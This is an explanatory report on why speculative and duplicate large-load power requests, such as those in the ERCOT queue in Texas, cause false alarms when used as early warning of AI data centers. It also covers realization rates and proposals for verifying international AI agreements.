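# Speculative and duplicate power requests as a source of false alarms in early warning of AI data centers

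## What is a large-load request, and why use it as early warning?

A large-load request is an application to an electric utility or grid operator for power at a single site that will use a lot of it, such as a data center, a hydrogen plant or a large factory. In the United States, most such requests now come from data centers, and developers file them before they build, sometimes many years ahead. A government that wants early warning of where large AI data centers will be built could therefore start with utilities' records of these requests.

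Those files do not reliably show which data centers will be built. Some requests are speculative, meaning that the applicant has made no firm commitment to build and may lack a customer, financing or land. Others are duplicates, which arise when a developer who intends to build one data center asks for power in several places and keeps the best offer. An authority that treated every request as a real project would raise false alarms, which are alerts about data centers that are never built or are built somewhere else. If it waited until it was certain, it would have some missed projects, which are real data centers that produce no alert in time.

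### Units and parties

A megawatt (MW) is a million watts of electric power, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. ERCOT (2026), the organization that runs most of the Texas grid, equates 75 MW with the demand of 18,750 homes at peak hours. At the same rate, a gigawatt would supply 250,000 homes. Texas treats a site as a large load at 75 MW or more, but other places set lower thresholds. *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection* (Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US Department of Energy, gives a threshold of 20 MW in Oregon law. In the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across a group of central states, the threshold is 10 or 50 MW, depending on the voltage.

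AI computing power is usually measured against the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW. At that rate, a 75 MW site could hold the equivalent of roughly 75,000 H100s.

Five parties are involved in a request. The developer finds the land, files the request and constructs the building. The end-use customer is the company that will run the computers, and it is often not the developer. One industry veteran cited by Powell and colleagues sells space to customers two or three years before completion. The utility owns the local wires and has a general obligation to serve load. An investor-owned utility earns its profit on the infrastructure it builds. In much of the country, a grid operator such as ERCOT coordinates the high-voltage network across many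 utilities and assesses the combined effect of their new customers on it. The regulator, usually a state public utility commission, approves the rules and decides which customers pay for new lines. The utility, grid operator and regulator can do their jobs without knowing what the computers will be used for.

### One request, from inquiry to energization

Most US utilities have handled large-load requests one at a time, without the standard queue that power plants go through. A queue here means all the requests a utility or operator has received that have not yet been served, refused or withdrawn. Texas has moved furthest from handling requests one at a time, so a hypothetical 300 MW data center there is a useful example.

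A developer starts by asking the local utility whether it could supply, say, 300 MW to a site. According to Powell and colleagues, many utilities treat even a tentative inquiry as a formal application and spend engineers' time on it. At this point the utility has an applicant, a requested amount of power and a location.

Next, the developer submits technical documents, and engineers study whether the existing lines can carry the load and what new equipment it would need. ERCOT used to study projects one at a time, and each new project could change the results for projects further along. Klug reports in *ERCOT Develops New Batch Study Process for Large Load Interconnections* that ERCOT had written its rules for 40 to 50 large loads at a time and then received 225 new requests in one year. In June 2026 the Texas regulator approved a different method, in which ERCOT studies all eligible projects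 together. Documents for the first group, Batch Zero, were due on July 10, 2026, and ERCOT plans to tell each applicant in spring 2027 how much power it can have. Some projects keep capacity from earlier studies. The rest may get all they asked for, part of it, or a place in a later batch. The Southwest Power Pool aims to be much quicker, with a target of 90 days for most requests.

The operator learns a lot about the grid from a finished study but fairly little about the project. Utilities often still do not know how fast a site's demand will rise and fall or how much backup supply it will need.

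Agreement and payment come next. ERCOT's current plan gives Batch Zero developers until June 2027 to post financial security and prove site control. Financial security is money or a bank guarantee that developers can lose if they drop or shrink the project, and site control is a documented right to use the land. Klug notes that a developer who meets the deadline gets capacity reserved in future studies. The posted security is the operator's first evidence that somebody is prepared to lose money over the 300 MW. ERCOT then plans to publish a final transmission plan in fall 2027, more than a year after the documents came in.

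A request gives from about a year to well over five years of warning, depending on the local grid. Powell and colleagues estimate that a data center takes six to twelve months to design and build, while the transmission projects that many data centers need take five to ten years. If our imaginary site has to wait for a new line, the developer may have no reason to start building until years after signing. If the site is beside a strong line with spare capacity, the whole process can be short. The same veteran developer recalls that a few years ago he could get power almost anywhere in the country within a year.

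Energization is when the utility connects the site and allows it to draw power. From then on, a meter records how much power the site uses, whereas every earlier figure was the applicant's own forecast.

### What a request offers, and what it leaves out

Large-load requests are attractive as early warning mainly because they can reveal a project before satellites can. Large data centers are already hard to hide once they are built. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, software searching satellite images recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample. But a power request can exist before construction starts and before the end-use customer has ordered any chips, perhaps even before those chips have been designed. It also includes a size and a location, which an authority would need to decide whether a project deserves attention and where to send an inspector.

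Utilities already collect the information in large-load requests because they need it to plan the grid. By mid-2026, ERCOT alone was tracking requests for more than 438,000 MW. However, Powell and colleagues point out that people outside the process can often learn little about which projects are waiting, who owns them, where they are or how they are progressing. They favor more openness, balanced against grid security and developers' business secrets. A national authority would need legal access to the files of many utilities, which use different thresholds and forms.

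The largest gap in the files is that they don't show whether a site is for AI. Data centers account for nearly 90% of the requests in the Texas queue, and the rest include cryptocurrency operations and industrial plants, but "data center" also covers ordinary cloud storage and corporate computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than 80% of data center electricity in 2024 went to work other than AI. The AI share has surely grown since, and it is probably higher among the largest new sites, but the megawatts requested can't show whether a particular site is for AI. Even after a site is connected, its electricity use is weak evidence. AI data centers draw a high, flat load day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, some refrigerated warehouses and factories that never stop. Koopmanschap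 and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency sites, the largest of them up to 500 MW. To learn whether a planned site is for AI, an authority would have to ask who the end-use customer is and what chips that company is buying.

Some requests understate a project's size. ERCOT now offers faster connection to developers who build their own power plant on site, and its rules let that plant offset the transmission capacity they need. Almost all of these developers still want a grid connection, so they will usually file a request, but the figure in it may be well below the power the computers draw.

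A threshold in megawatts misses small sites. Scher and Thiergart worry about distributed training, in which a developer trains one AI system across many data centers at once. Their example is 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each. They estimate that each site needs about 6 MW, so the 20 together would draw about 120 MW, but none would count as a large load in Texas. More efficient chips also allow more computing below the threshold. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, the work of a 75 MW site would fit into less than 30 MW two years later, so the threshold would have to fall steadily to catch the same amount of computing.

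Power requests are much better suited to detecting companies that build openly than governments that cheat, because a state that wanted to hide a project could avoid filing one. It could use an existing data center or generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart count roughly 500 existing data centers worldwide with more than 10 MW, and note that a naval reactor can supply tens of megawatts or more.

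### What the published proposals would have states declare

Detailed proposals already exist for states to report their AI hardware to one another. The fullest treaty text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China to cap the scale of AI training. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each state would have to find every set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, move it into a declared facility, and hand over a register of locations, types and quantities. States would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s draw perhaps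 20 kilowatts, thousands of times less than a large load, so power requests could never reveal all the hardware the register is meant to list.

The treaty would require states to give only 14 days' notice before any transfer of AI chips, and its article on declared facilities does not require them to report data centers that are only planned. An appendix sketches a looser, earlier stage in which the United States and China would exchange confidential yearly disclosures, including the locations and capacities of data centers, and would warn each other of major training runs. One precedent that Scher and colleagues cite, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, provided for earlier notice, as states agreed to notify one another when they replaced a capital ship.

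Several of these proposals use energy data to catch lies. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest checking a state's list of data centers for omissions by comparing it with information about the state's electrical infrastructure. They see a serious obstacle, since a map of a country's major power loads is also a map of targets. They discuss letting each side feed its data into a secure computation that reveals only whether the two match, but concede that a cunning participant might still learn too much. Scher and colleagues are less worried, and call electricity data generally less sensitive than other intelligence. They are probably right about a single site, but a complete list of a country's pending large-load requests, with sizes and locations, comes much closer to the map of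 targets that worries Harack and colleagues.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the research organization RAND, puts less weight on the grid. Its plan for exposing hidden data centers relies on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. It would measure power mainly inside data centers that a state has already declared, to check whether the reported computing is accurate. Scher and Thiergart go further and advise prioritizing chips over data centers, because few factories make the chips and because small, scattered sites draw too little power to stand out. They still want inspectors to watch data center construction, and they think that focusing on data centers may be enough where nobody is trying hard to deceive, as in domestic regulation. Power requests are most likely to be useful in that setting.

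Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including all those above and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024), an earlier survey of ways to detect unauthorized training and unauthorized data centers. Seven of the eight include a registry of where chips are. Five include monitoring of power consumption, which can begin only after a site is energized. The comparison lists 34 kinds of measure, but neither a register of planned data centers nor the use of power requests is among them. None of the 34 deals with plans that are never carried out. A registry of plans would need a rule for such cases from its first day, whereas a registry of existing chips hardly needs one, because an inspector can count the chips.

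No notification regime in force is known to rely on power requests, though this is not based on a survey of national laws. Recent US measures start instead with the finished model. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis from the law firm King & Spalding, describes a voluntary federal framework under which companies may submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. It also covers a package of 2026 bills that would extend federal oversight to the data centers behind the models. One of those bills would give the National Security Agency access to a new frontier model at least 21 days before it goes on the market.

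## Why do developers file requests they may never use?

Developers file extra requests because each one usually costs little and could turn out to be worth a great deal. Techstrong IT reports that by August 2026 developers had asked US utilities for more than 1,066 GW for data centers, and that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to supply about 28% of it. The rest would go unsupplied for several reasons, and each would lead an early-warning system to make a different mistake.

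### Six kinds of unreliable request

The most familiar case is a developer who requests power from several utilities for the same project. Jason Carolan, chief innovation officer of the US data center operator Flexential, told Latitude Media in 2025 that the company often talks to several power providers at once to gauge which request will succeed first. In Canary Media's *Utilities are flying blind on data center demand*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey describes developers who may approach five or more utilities about a single data center.

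Severin Borenstein, an energy economist at the University of California, Berkeley, also said at a conference in August 2026 that developers routinely file duplicate requests in several utility territories, without intending to build every project, to get a place wherever power becomes available first (Broadband Breakfast, *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated*, 2026). He said that utilities, grid operators and regulators all know the queues are inflated, but that people in the public debate treat them as a preview of what is coming.

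Customers may also make several requests for one project to the same utility, according to *Speed to Power*, a study for the US Department of Energy (Kahrl and Frick, 2026). Suppose a developer plans a 600 MW campus between two substations and asks for 600 MW at each because it doesn't know which has room. The utility now has 1,200 MW on file for a 600 MW campus. If the developer had instead asked for 300 MW at each substation because it needed both, neither request would be surplus. In both cases the utility would see two requests from one applicant at neighboring points on the grid, so it would have to ask whether the developer needs both.

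Rival developers may also request power to serve the same customer. Suppose a cloud company wants 300 MW in Ohio, and three developers each request power for a site they hope to lease to it. All three are sincere and may not know about each other, but the company will rent only one site. There is less evidence of this than of duplicates from a single developer. Peter Freed, Meta's former director of energy strategy, told Latitude Media that technology companies receive bids for the same project several times and take a while to notice. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), a report for an environmental law group, quotes an executive at the pipeline company Williams who saw one project counted two or three times because different companies were developing pieces of it.

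Some applicants don't plan to build or run a data center. They look for land near a transmission line, try to secure a promise of power, and sell the site. Pascus (2026), in *Rise of the Data Center ‘Wildcatters’*, compares them to the prospectors who bought land and drilled in the hope of finding oil. Some pay only for an option on the land, which keeps it off the market while they pursue the power. Curt Holcomb of the property firm JLL told Pascus that rural land worth $2 a square foot three years ago can sell for $25 once it has power and water. Holcomb also attributes half of the large-load requests in Texas to such entrepreneurs, though he doesn't explain how he counted. In June 2026, The Texas Tribune reported that a company could get in line there just by filling out an information form.

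A developer with a real project may ask for more power than the site will use. *Forecasting for Large Loads* (2025), by ESIG, an association of grid engineers and planners, cites ERCOT's finding that Texas data centers due to open between 2022 and 2024 drew only 49.8% of the power requested for them. Part of that gap may be temporary, since a data center can take years to reach full capacity. But Latitude Media's *Distinguishing signal from noise in the data center market* reports that developers also file oversized requests to secure a place in the queue. Contracts can also encourage large requests, since several utilities penalize customers who exceed their contracted capacity, according to London Economics International. Other utilities discourage oversized requests by charging for a minimum share of the contracted amount.

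Finally, a company may intend to build and then change its mind. Microsoft gave up reservations for as much as 2 GW of data center capacity in the first months of 2025, according to Utility Dive. London Economics International cites a report that Microsoft was slowing or pausing even some projects that already had power and all their approvals. Checking documents at filing could not have revealed a decision the company had not yet made.

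### Errors about where and errors about whether

Suppose a developer is certain to build one data center and requests power for it in four states, one of which will be the final site. If an authority raised an alert for every request, it would be right that a data center was coming, but three of its four alerts would be false alarms because they named the wrong state.

Now suppose that four land speculators each file for one site, and that each site independently has a one in four chance of becoming a data center. On average, one alert in four would again be right, but there is a 32% chance that no site is built, a 42% chance that exactly one is, and a 26% chance that two or more are. The authority would not know whether there would be a data center at all. If it learned that the four requests in the first example belonged together, it could replace the four alerts with one that listed four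 possible locations. Grouping the speculators' requests would not help, because each could succeed or fail separately.

| Request | What is behind it | What an authority could get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One developer asks several utilities | One project | Where |
| One developer applies at several substations for one campus | One project | How large |
| Rival developers pursue one customer | One customer and several competing sites | Where, and who will build |
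| A land broker wants a powered site to sell | No project yet | Whether |
| A developer overstates the size | One smaller project | How large |
| A company later abandons its plan | One project, at first | Whether |

These kinds of requests overlap. For instance, a land broker can ask two utilities about the same parcel, or ask for twice the power that any buyer would want.

A speculative power request can also lead to a real data center. Cloverleaf Infrastructure, a Seattle startup led by a former Microsoft executive, secured 1.3 GW of power for a 1,900-acre site and sold the site to the operator Vantage Data Centers for $200 million. Pascus reports that the land will hold a $15 billion complex for Oracle and OpenAI. If Cloverleaf had no committed customer when it applied, its request was speculative, because the term describes the applicant's commitment at that time. In that case, an authority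 that discarded every speculative request would have missed an early sign of a very large AI site.

A sale like this may give the utility new information. *When power becomes the property*, a guide by the brokerage Kidder Mathews, explains that rights to power usually come from contracts with the utility, so they don't pass automatically to whoever buys the land. The seller usually needs the utility's consent to transfer them. The utility would then learn the name of the new holder, who may be much more likely to build than the seller.

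A company that files in four places and builds in two is harder to classify. If it wanted two data centers from the start, two of its requests were surplus, but nobody could have known which two until it chose. If it wanted only one and its business then grew, it began with three surplus requests and ended with two. "Duplicate" therefore describes the group of requests, and it fits a particular request only after the company has settled on another site. Even then the label may not last, because companies frequently return to sites they passed over, according to Freed and Clements (2025). An authority that deleted the rejected sites as soon as construction began at the chosen one could miss the next project.

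The land developer Tract dropped a plan for 30 buildings near Phoenix in 2024 after local opposition, Utility Dive reports, and it has proposed three 500 MW campuses in Minnesota. Also in 2024, it paid $136 million for 2,100 acres elsewhere near Phoenix, where it plans a 1.8 GW campus, according to The Real Deal's *Tract pays $136M for 2,100 acres near Phoenix for data center campus* (2024). Tract (2025) then announced a site in Caldwell County, Texas, for more than 2 GW, with the first power due in 2028. An affiliate, Fleet Data Centers, has raised money to build a 230 MW data center in Nevada that already has a tenant for all of its space, according to the law firm Milbank (2026). These sites are not obviously alternatives to one another, since Tract could find users for all of them. The cancellation near Phoenix would therefore have been a poor predictor of whether the Nevada project would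 succeed.

### What an extra request is worth

A request works like a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to do something later. According to London Economics International, a developer usually files a request first and decides whether to sign a contract only after the utility has worked out what new equipment would cost and when power could arrive. Powell and colleagues point out that some applicants file mainly to get this information.

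Filing another request makes financial sense when

p × V > C

where p is the chance that the developer will use the request, V is the value of having power at that place, and C is the cost of filing. Karl Rábago, a former Texas utility commissioner, described the same comparison to Utility Dive. When a place in the queue costs less than the chance of using it is worth, he said, "you'll buy queue positions all day long."

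Texas law sets a study fee of at least $100,000 for large loads. Suppose getting power on time at a 300 MW site would be worth $20 million to the developer, and a $100,000 fee is the only cost. The request is then worth filing if the developer sees more than a 1 in 200 chance of using it ($100,000 / $20 million = 0.5%).

The same numbers show how many duplicates one project could justify. Suppose the developer wants a single data center, and each utility independently has a 30% chance of delivering power on time. The first request is worth 30% of $20 million, or $6 million. The second is useful only if the first fails, so the chance of using it is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, and it is worth $4.2 million. In general, request number n is worth

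0.3 × 0.7ⁿ⁻¹ × $20 million

With one request, the developer has a 30% chance of getting power on time. Four requests raise that chance to 76%, and twelve raise it to almost 99%. The twelfth request is still worth about $119,000, which is more than the fee. The thirteenth is worth about $83,000, which is less than the fee, so the developer stops at twelve.

Real developers also pay for engineers, lawyers and options on land. If each request costs a total of $500,000, the developer in this example stops at seven, and larger deposits would reduce the number further. The utilities' chances are also not really independent, because a national shortage of transformers could delay all of them. That would make the later requests less valuable as insurance.

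The calculation is different for land speculators, because selling one site doesn't prevent them from selling another. Morris Betesh, a property financier quoted by Pascus, says that land bought for $50 million might sell for $300 million, and that speculators plan on two of every ten bets succeeding. A 20% chance of gaining $250 million is worth $50 million, or 500 times the study fee, before the speculator's other costs. Thunder Said Energy's *Electrical service agreements*, a 2026 consultancy report, tracked 20 land deals and found several with annual returns above 100%. It concludes that such returns could justify planning five projects for every one built, which matches Betesh's ratio. But completed sales leave out speculators who never found a buyer, so typical returns are probably much lower. Holcomb thinks the best days of this business are over, partly because so many landowners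 are now trying it.

Once a developer has paid to file a request, keeping it open may cost nothing, so the developer has little reason to withdraw it even when they are very unlikely to use it. Muir reports in *‘Phantom’ data centres muddy forecasts for US power needs* that developers leave plans in the queue after the projects are no longer viable. A queue can therefore keep growing even if developers don't plan to build more.

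### The developers' defense

By 2025 Carolan, the Flexential executive, was asking utilities for their plans five to seven years ahead. With waits that long, relying on one request is risky, because a developer who learns in the third year that a new power line is delayed would have to start again with another utility, behind everyone who had applied there in the meantime.

Developers also risk having a state pause or ban their projects. Pascus reports that New York imposed a one-year pause on the largest data centers in July 2026 and that lawmakers in at least 15 states were considering bans. Broadband Breakfast reports that the governor of Texas has also paused new projects pending a review. A developer that had filed in only one of these states could lose years.

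Even the largest technology companies hedge in this way. Astrid Atkinson, a former Google engineering director who now runs a grid software company, told Utility Dive that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google propose several times as many projects as they are likely to need. She attributes this to uncertainty about power and permits, and says that less experienced developers abandon an even larger share. Freed and Clements think it is sensible for a company to consider a small handful of sites at once, but they want utilities to discourage speculation. The distinction is reasonable but has no sharp boundary. Industry insiders told Latitude Media that they suspect some applicants of pursuing dozens of requests at once, which is more than the small handful Freed and Clements consider sensible.

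In Power Magazine's *Phantom Data Centers Didn’t Break the Power Grid*, Tom Bailey, Flexential's vice president for energy, complains about requests from developers, private equity funds, land brokers and shell companies, many of which lack land, a construction schedule or a customer. These applicants compete with Flexential for power, so he has an interest in the matter. He writes that serious operators secure a utility contract before they buy land, make the purchase conditional on the utility's commitment, and phase their demand over several years.

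Bailey's approach is careful, but it makes serious operators harder to recognize. An operator that waits for a power contract before buying land has no deed to show when it first applies, and neither do many speculators. The utility would need other evidence, such as the company's finances or past projects, to tell them apart.

The industry also warns against discounting requests too heavily. Aaron Tinjum of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told Muir that forecasters had underestimated demand and that the necessary infrastructure had not been ready when data centers arrived. A government seeking early warning could make a similar error and miss a project.

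A developer that intends to build and faces a long wait has good reason to file in several places, but not to leave abandoned projects in the queue, where they can delay other applicants and take up engineers' time. Even when a developer sincerely plans to build one data center, most of its requests can be false leads.

### Who is behind a request?

The name on a request often reveals little. Utility Dive reports that developers and their agents hide land purchases and other early work behind vaguely named companies and confidentiality agreements to avoid alerting competitors or local opponents. A shell company, which has little or no business of its own, can hold the land and apply for power without using its owner's name. If a developer sets up a different shell company for each possible site, four utilities could receive requests for the same data center from four apparently unrelated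 applicants.

Utilities can't easily correct this by comparing the requests they receive. Koomey says they don't share information about these inquiries with one another, and that no national or regional tracking system is publicly available. ESIG also finds that utilities usually can't see whether an applicant is considering other sites. Some states now require applicants to disclose similar requests, but Kahrl and Frick say it is often difficult to tell which projects are duplicates.

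Confidentiality can also hide the end-use customer of a project that is well beyond the speculative stage. In May 2026 the developer Hut 8 announced a 15-year lease worth at least $9.8 billion for an AI data center in Nueces County, Texas, on a campus with approval for up to 1 GW. Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) reports that the company declined to name the tenant, describing it only as a "high-investment-grade company." An authority that assumed a project was speculative because its customer wasn't publicly named would have misjudged this site.

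## How many requests become data centers?

In April 2026, large loads in Texas were using about 1% of the power that developers had requested there. Nationally, Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit about 28% of the requested power. Texas data centers that had opened drew about half the power requested for them. These percentages measure different things, and none is the chance that a new request will become a data center.

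### The Texas queue

Large load requests in Texas roughly doubled in about four months. ERCOT was tracking about 226 GW in December 2025 (Wang, 2025, *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth*). In *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update*, Billo (2026) told ERCOT's board that the grid operator had received 198 new requests in the first quarter of 2026, almost as many as in all of 2025, and that the total had reached about 410 GW. ERCOT's monthly report for April put the total at 445.8 GW.

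The total also falls when developers cancel. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) attributes a slight drop in February and early March to cancellations. In mid-June ERCOT reported a total of more than 438 GW. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), which the operator's chief executive presented to a state Senate committee on July 29, puts the total at about 474 GW as of June. Governor Greg Abbott used the same figure in August when he ordered an audit of the queue. For comparison, the highest demand ever recorded on the Texas grid is 85.5 GW.

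The April report also shows how far the requests had progressed:

| Stage in April 2026 | GW | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Planning requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to energize, not operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Energized | 5.9 | 1.3% |
| Total | 445.8 | 100% |

Two of these rows are easy to misread. The energized row adds up the highest demand each site has ever reached, even if the sites peaked at different times, according to the definitions in ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026). It doesn't show how much power those sites requested. The "no studies" row includes some projects that have studies, because when ERCOT approves only part of a project's power, it moves the rest back into that row.

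The anonymous website lli-radar compiles ERCOT's slides. Its page *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live* divides operating power by requested power and gets 0.9%. Its 3.9 GW figure, for March, is well below the 5.9 GW in ERCOT's April report. Both sources list about 9 GW as approved to energize, so they differ mainly on how much of that was running.

### Why 1% is not a success rate

Most of the power in the Texas queue was requested so recently that the data centers would probably be unfinished even if construction had started on the day of filing. About half of the April total had appeared since December. Many of the projects also have to wait years for a transmission line.

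A fast-growing queue would have a low completion rate even if every project succeeded. Suppose requests double every year and every data center opens exactly four years after its developer files. The total ever requested would then be 16 times what it was four years earlier, so only 1/16 of it, or about 6%, would be in operation.

Withdrawals distort the percentage in the other direction, because canceled projects drop out of the total. If developers withdrew 300 GW of the Texas requests, the energized share would rise from 1.3% to 4% even if no new data center came online. An operator that removes dead projects promptly will therefore seem to have a higher success rate than one that lets them accumulate.

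Government decisions can also delay projects that are otherwise finished. After Abbott's order, ERCOT stopped approving the energization of data centers and cryptocurrency sites of 75 MW or more until it had checked which projects were eligible for Batch Zero, its first joint study of large loads. The pause affected 17 sites that were due to connect by the end of 2026 and had completed every other step. Their combined peak demand is expected to reach 6.6 GW within five years, which is more than all the energized large loads in the April report. Anyone who measured success at the end of 2026 could count these sites as failures, although they may be among the most certain projects in the state.

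### Following one year's requests to an outcome

A better method is to take all the requests filed in one year, including those later withdrawn, and check what had happened to each by a fixed date. In the invented example below, developers filed 100 requests totaling 40,000 MW in 2022, and an authority checked their outcomes at the end of 2026.

| Outcome by the end of 2026 | Requests | MW requested | MW in use |
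|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | 12 | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| Under construction | 10 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Agreement signed, no construction | 13 | 5,600 | 0 |
| Still waiting | 25 | 12,000 | 0 |
| Withdrawn, built at another site | 15 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Withdrawn, nothing built | 25 | 11,000 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 40,000 | 1,200 |

The realization rate is the share of the requested power that is in use by the chosen date, so here it is 1,200 / 40,000, or 3%. Counted by number of requests, 12% led to an operating data center. If the authority left out the 48 requests whose outcome was still open, the success rate would be 12 out of 52, or 23%. All three percentages are correct, and a newspaper could report any of them as the share of requests that become data centers.

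Grid planners need the 3% figure because they have to supply the megawatts. For early warning, the count of projects is more useful, since an alert about a 300 MW data center is still right if the site opens and draws 150 MW. The authority would want to repeat the check in later years, because the share of successful requests would rise from 12% to 22% if all ten sites under construction opened. The 15 projects built elsewhere need their own row because alerts about them would have been wrong only about the location.

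ERCOT's regular public updates give totals for the whole queue, which are not enough to fill in such a table. The table would require, for each request, a permanent identifier, the filing date, the original size, and the reason the request left the queue.

Counting projects and counting megawatts give different results in the available figures. In late July, 326 of 688 Texas projects, or 47%, appeared eligible for Batch Zero, but they accounted for only 41% of the requested power, according to Vegas. The other projects were larger on average, at about 810 MW compared with 630 MW. In April, ERCOT also knew of 157 smaller data center and cryptocurrency projects, between 25 and 75 MW each, which requested less than 9 GW in total. Adding them to the 688 large projects would increase the number of projects by 23% but the requested power by less than 2%.

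A small example from Minnesota comes closer to following projects over time. Utility Dive reports that developers had proposed at least 11 data center campuses near Minneapolis and St. Paul since 2020, and that by early 2025 only Meta's was under construction. That is about 9%, but some of the others may have been proposed only months earlier.

Astrid Atkinson, the grid software executive, told Utility Dive in 2025 that there were "conservatively" five to ten times as many requests as data centers being built. If the number of requests were steady, that would suggest that 10% to 20% of them become data centers. Because the number was growing quickly, the ratio probably understates the share that get built.

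### ERCOT's attempts at a realization rate

ERCOT's finding that recent Texas data centers drew 49.8% of the power requested for them seems to cover only completed data centers, so it probably doesn't show what share of proposed data centers get built. *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) lists data centers that were already energized in February 2025. ERCOT had approved 2,805 MW for them and had observed a peak demand of 1,397 MW, which is also 49.8%, so both figures may come from the same data.

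A 2023 state law required ERCOT to accept letters in which a utility officer vouches for a future customer that has not signed an agreement. *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* (Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel, 2025) reports that the utilities' 2025 forecast for 2030 included 281 large loads supported by such letters and 132 supported by contracts. By February 2025, 55.4% of the power promised in these letters for 2024 was in service.

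That rate may underestimate how many projects eventually open. A site due in December 2024 had only about two months to appear, and ERCOT found that new large loads came into service about 220 days late on average. But the rate describes projects that a utility officer had vouched for and expected to open soon, which are probably much more reliable than an ordinary new request.

ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025) multiplies the two rates. For a 100 MW data center supported only by an officer's letter, the calculation is

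100 MW × 0.554 × 0.498 = 27.6 MW

This makes sense if 55.4% is the share of power at sites that opened and 49.8% is the share of that power the sites use. If "in service" already meant power actually drawn, ERCOT would be discounting for the same shortfall twice.

ERCOT also applied different discounts to the same request for different purposes:

| What ERCOT counted for a 100 MW data center in 2025 | With a contract | With an officer's letter | Assumed delay |
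|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted forecast | 49.8 MW | 27.6 MW | 180 days |
| Transmission plan | 100 MW | 27.6 MW | None |
| Forecast of its own fee income | 49.8 MW | 10 MW | 365 days |

The last row converts a discount on energy into megawatts for comparison. ERCOT pays for its work with a fee on electricity use, and Vegas and colleagues explain that it wanted to budget conservatively. If it budgets for data centers that don't appear, it will be short of money. In transmission planning, counting too little could leave the state short of power lines. ERCOT therefore counted almost three times as much of the same doubtful request in its grid plan as in its budget.

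These discounts reduced the forecast for 2030 from 208 GW to 138 GW, Utility Dive reports. The consultancy Ascend then used 55.4% as the success rate for proposed loads across Texas in its own forecast of 120 GW, although that percentage came from one year of vouched-for projects.

The problem returned on a larger scale in April 2026, when the utilities' submissions produced a forecast of 367.8 GW for 2032, which ERCOT described as "not a prediction of what will be built." The forecast was doubtful even for 2026. It showed a peak of about 112 GW that year, while Utility Dive reports that ERCOT itself expected 90.5 to 98 GW that summer.

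Past construction also makes it very unlikely that all of the projects will be completed on time. During the gas boom of the early 2000s, companies added more than 27 GW of gas power plants in Texas over five years, according to Vegas and colleagues. Reaching 367.8 GW by 2032 would mean serving about 282 GW more than the record peak, roughly ten times the capacity added in those five years. This comparison can't identify which projects will fail.

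Texas rules allow ERCOT to ask for an adjustment based on "actual historical realization rates" or other credible and independent information, Texas Scorecard reports. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) describes two methods that ERCOT offered the regulator in May. The first was to calculate a new realization rate by taking the data centers and other computing sites that utilities had listed in a 2025 survey and that were due to open by March 1, 2026, and measuring how much had been energized. ERCOT's *System Operations Update* (2026) lists grid measurements and satellite data among the evidence for this calculation. The second method was to count the projects that passed into Batch Zero.

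ERCOT recommended Batch Zero even though the realization rate was available immediately. It argued that Batch Zero would lead to a transmission plan that companies could build, and that the industry had scrutinized its entry criteria more. The regulator agreed on June 18. ERCOT says the adjusted forecast will use only the "base load" projects, which are mature enough to keep the power allocated to them in earlier studies.

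This was a reasonable choice for planning power lines. A realization rate from projects due by early 2026 is weak evidence about projects due in 2032, which have had less time to find customers or fail. Planners also can't use it to predict where the surviving projects will be. But the Batch Zero total only reflects which developers submitted the right studies and documents, and ERCOT won't know for years how many of them will build.

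Outsiders also found it hard to predict which requests would pass. In June the consultancy Enverus expected 21.7 GW to enter Batch Zero, according to *ERCOT Large Load* (Haubert, 2026), while ERCOT expected more than 100 GW. The preliminary count in July was about 205 GW.

The adjusted forecast was due in mid-August, but Abbott's audit delayed it. ERCOT recommended waiting until it had finished classifying the projects, and scheduled its verification report for December 10, 2026. After 2026, forecasts will follow a stricter rule and include a large load only if it has a signed interconnection agreement that meets state requirements, according to an April ERCOT presentation.

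### Estimates for the whole United States

The 28% estimate of August 2026 probably comes from figures in Wood Mackenzie's *US data center pipeline* (2026). In the first quarter of that year, utilities had "high confidence" commitments to 303 GW of large loads, or 28.4% of the 1,066 GW requested. If the consultancy reached its estimate this way, the figure mainly measures what utilities had already accepted, and they could still accept some of the remaining 72%.

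A utility's commitment also doesn't mean that a project is under construction. Wood Mackenzie's earlier *US utilities have committed to 116 GW of large load capacity growth* included projects under construction in its total, but developers had disclosed only 17 GW as under construction. That is about 15% of the 116 GW, although the two figures may not cover the same projects.

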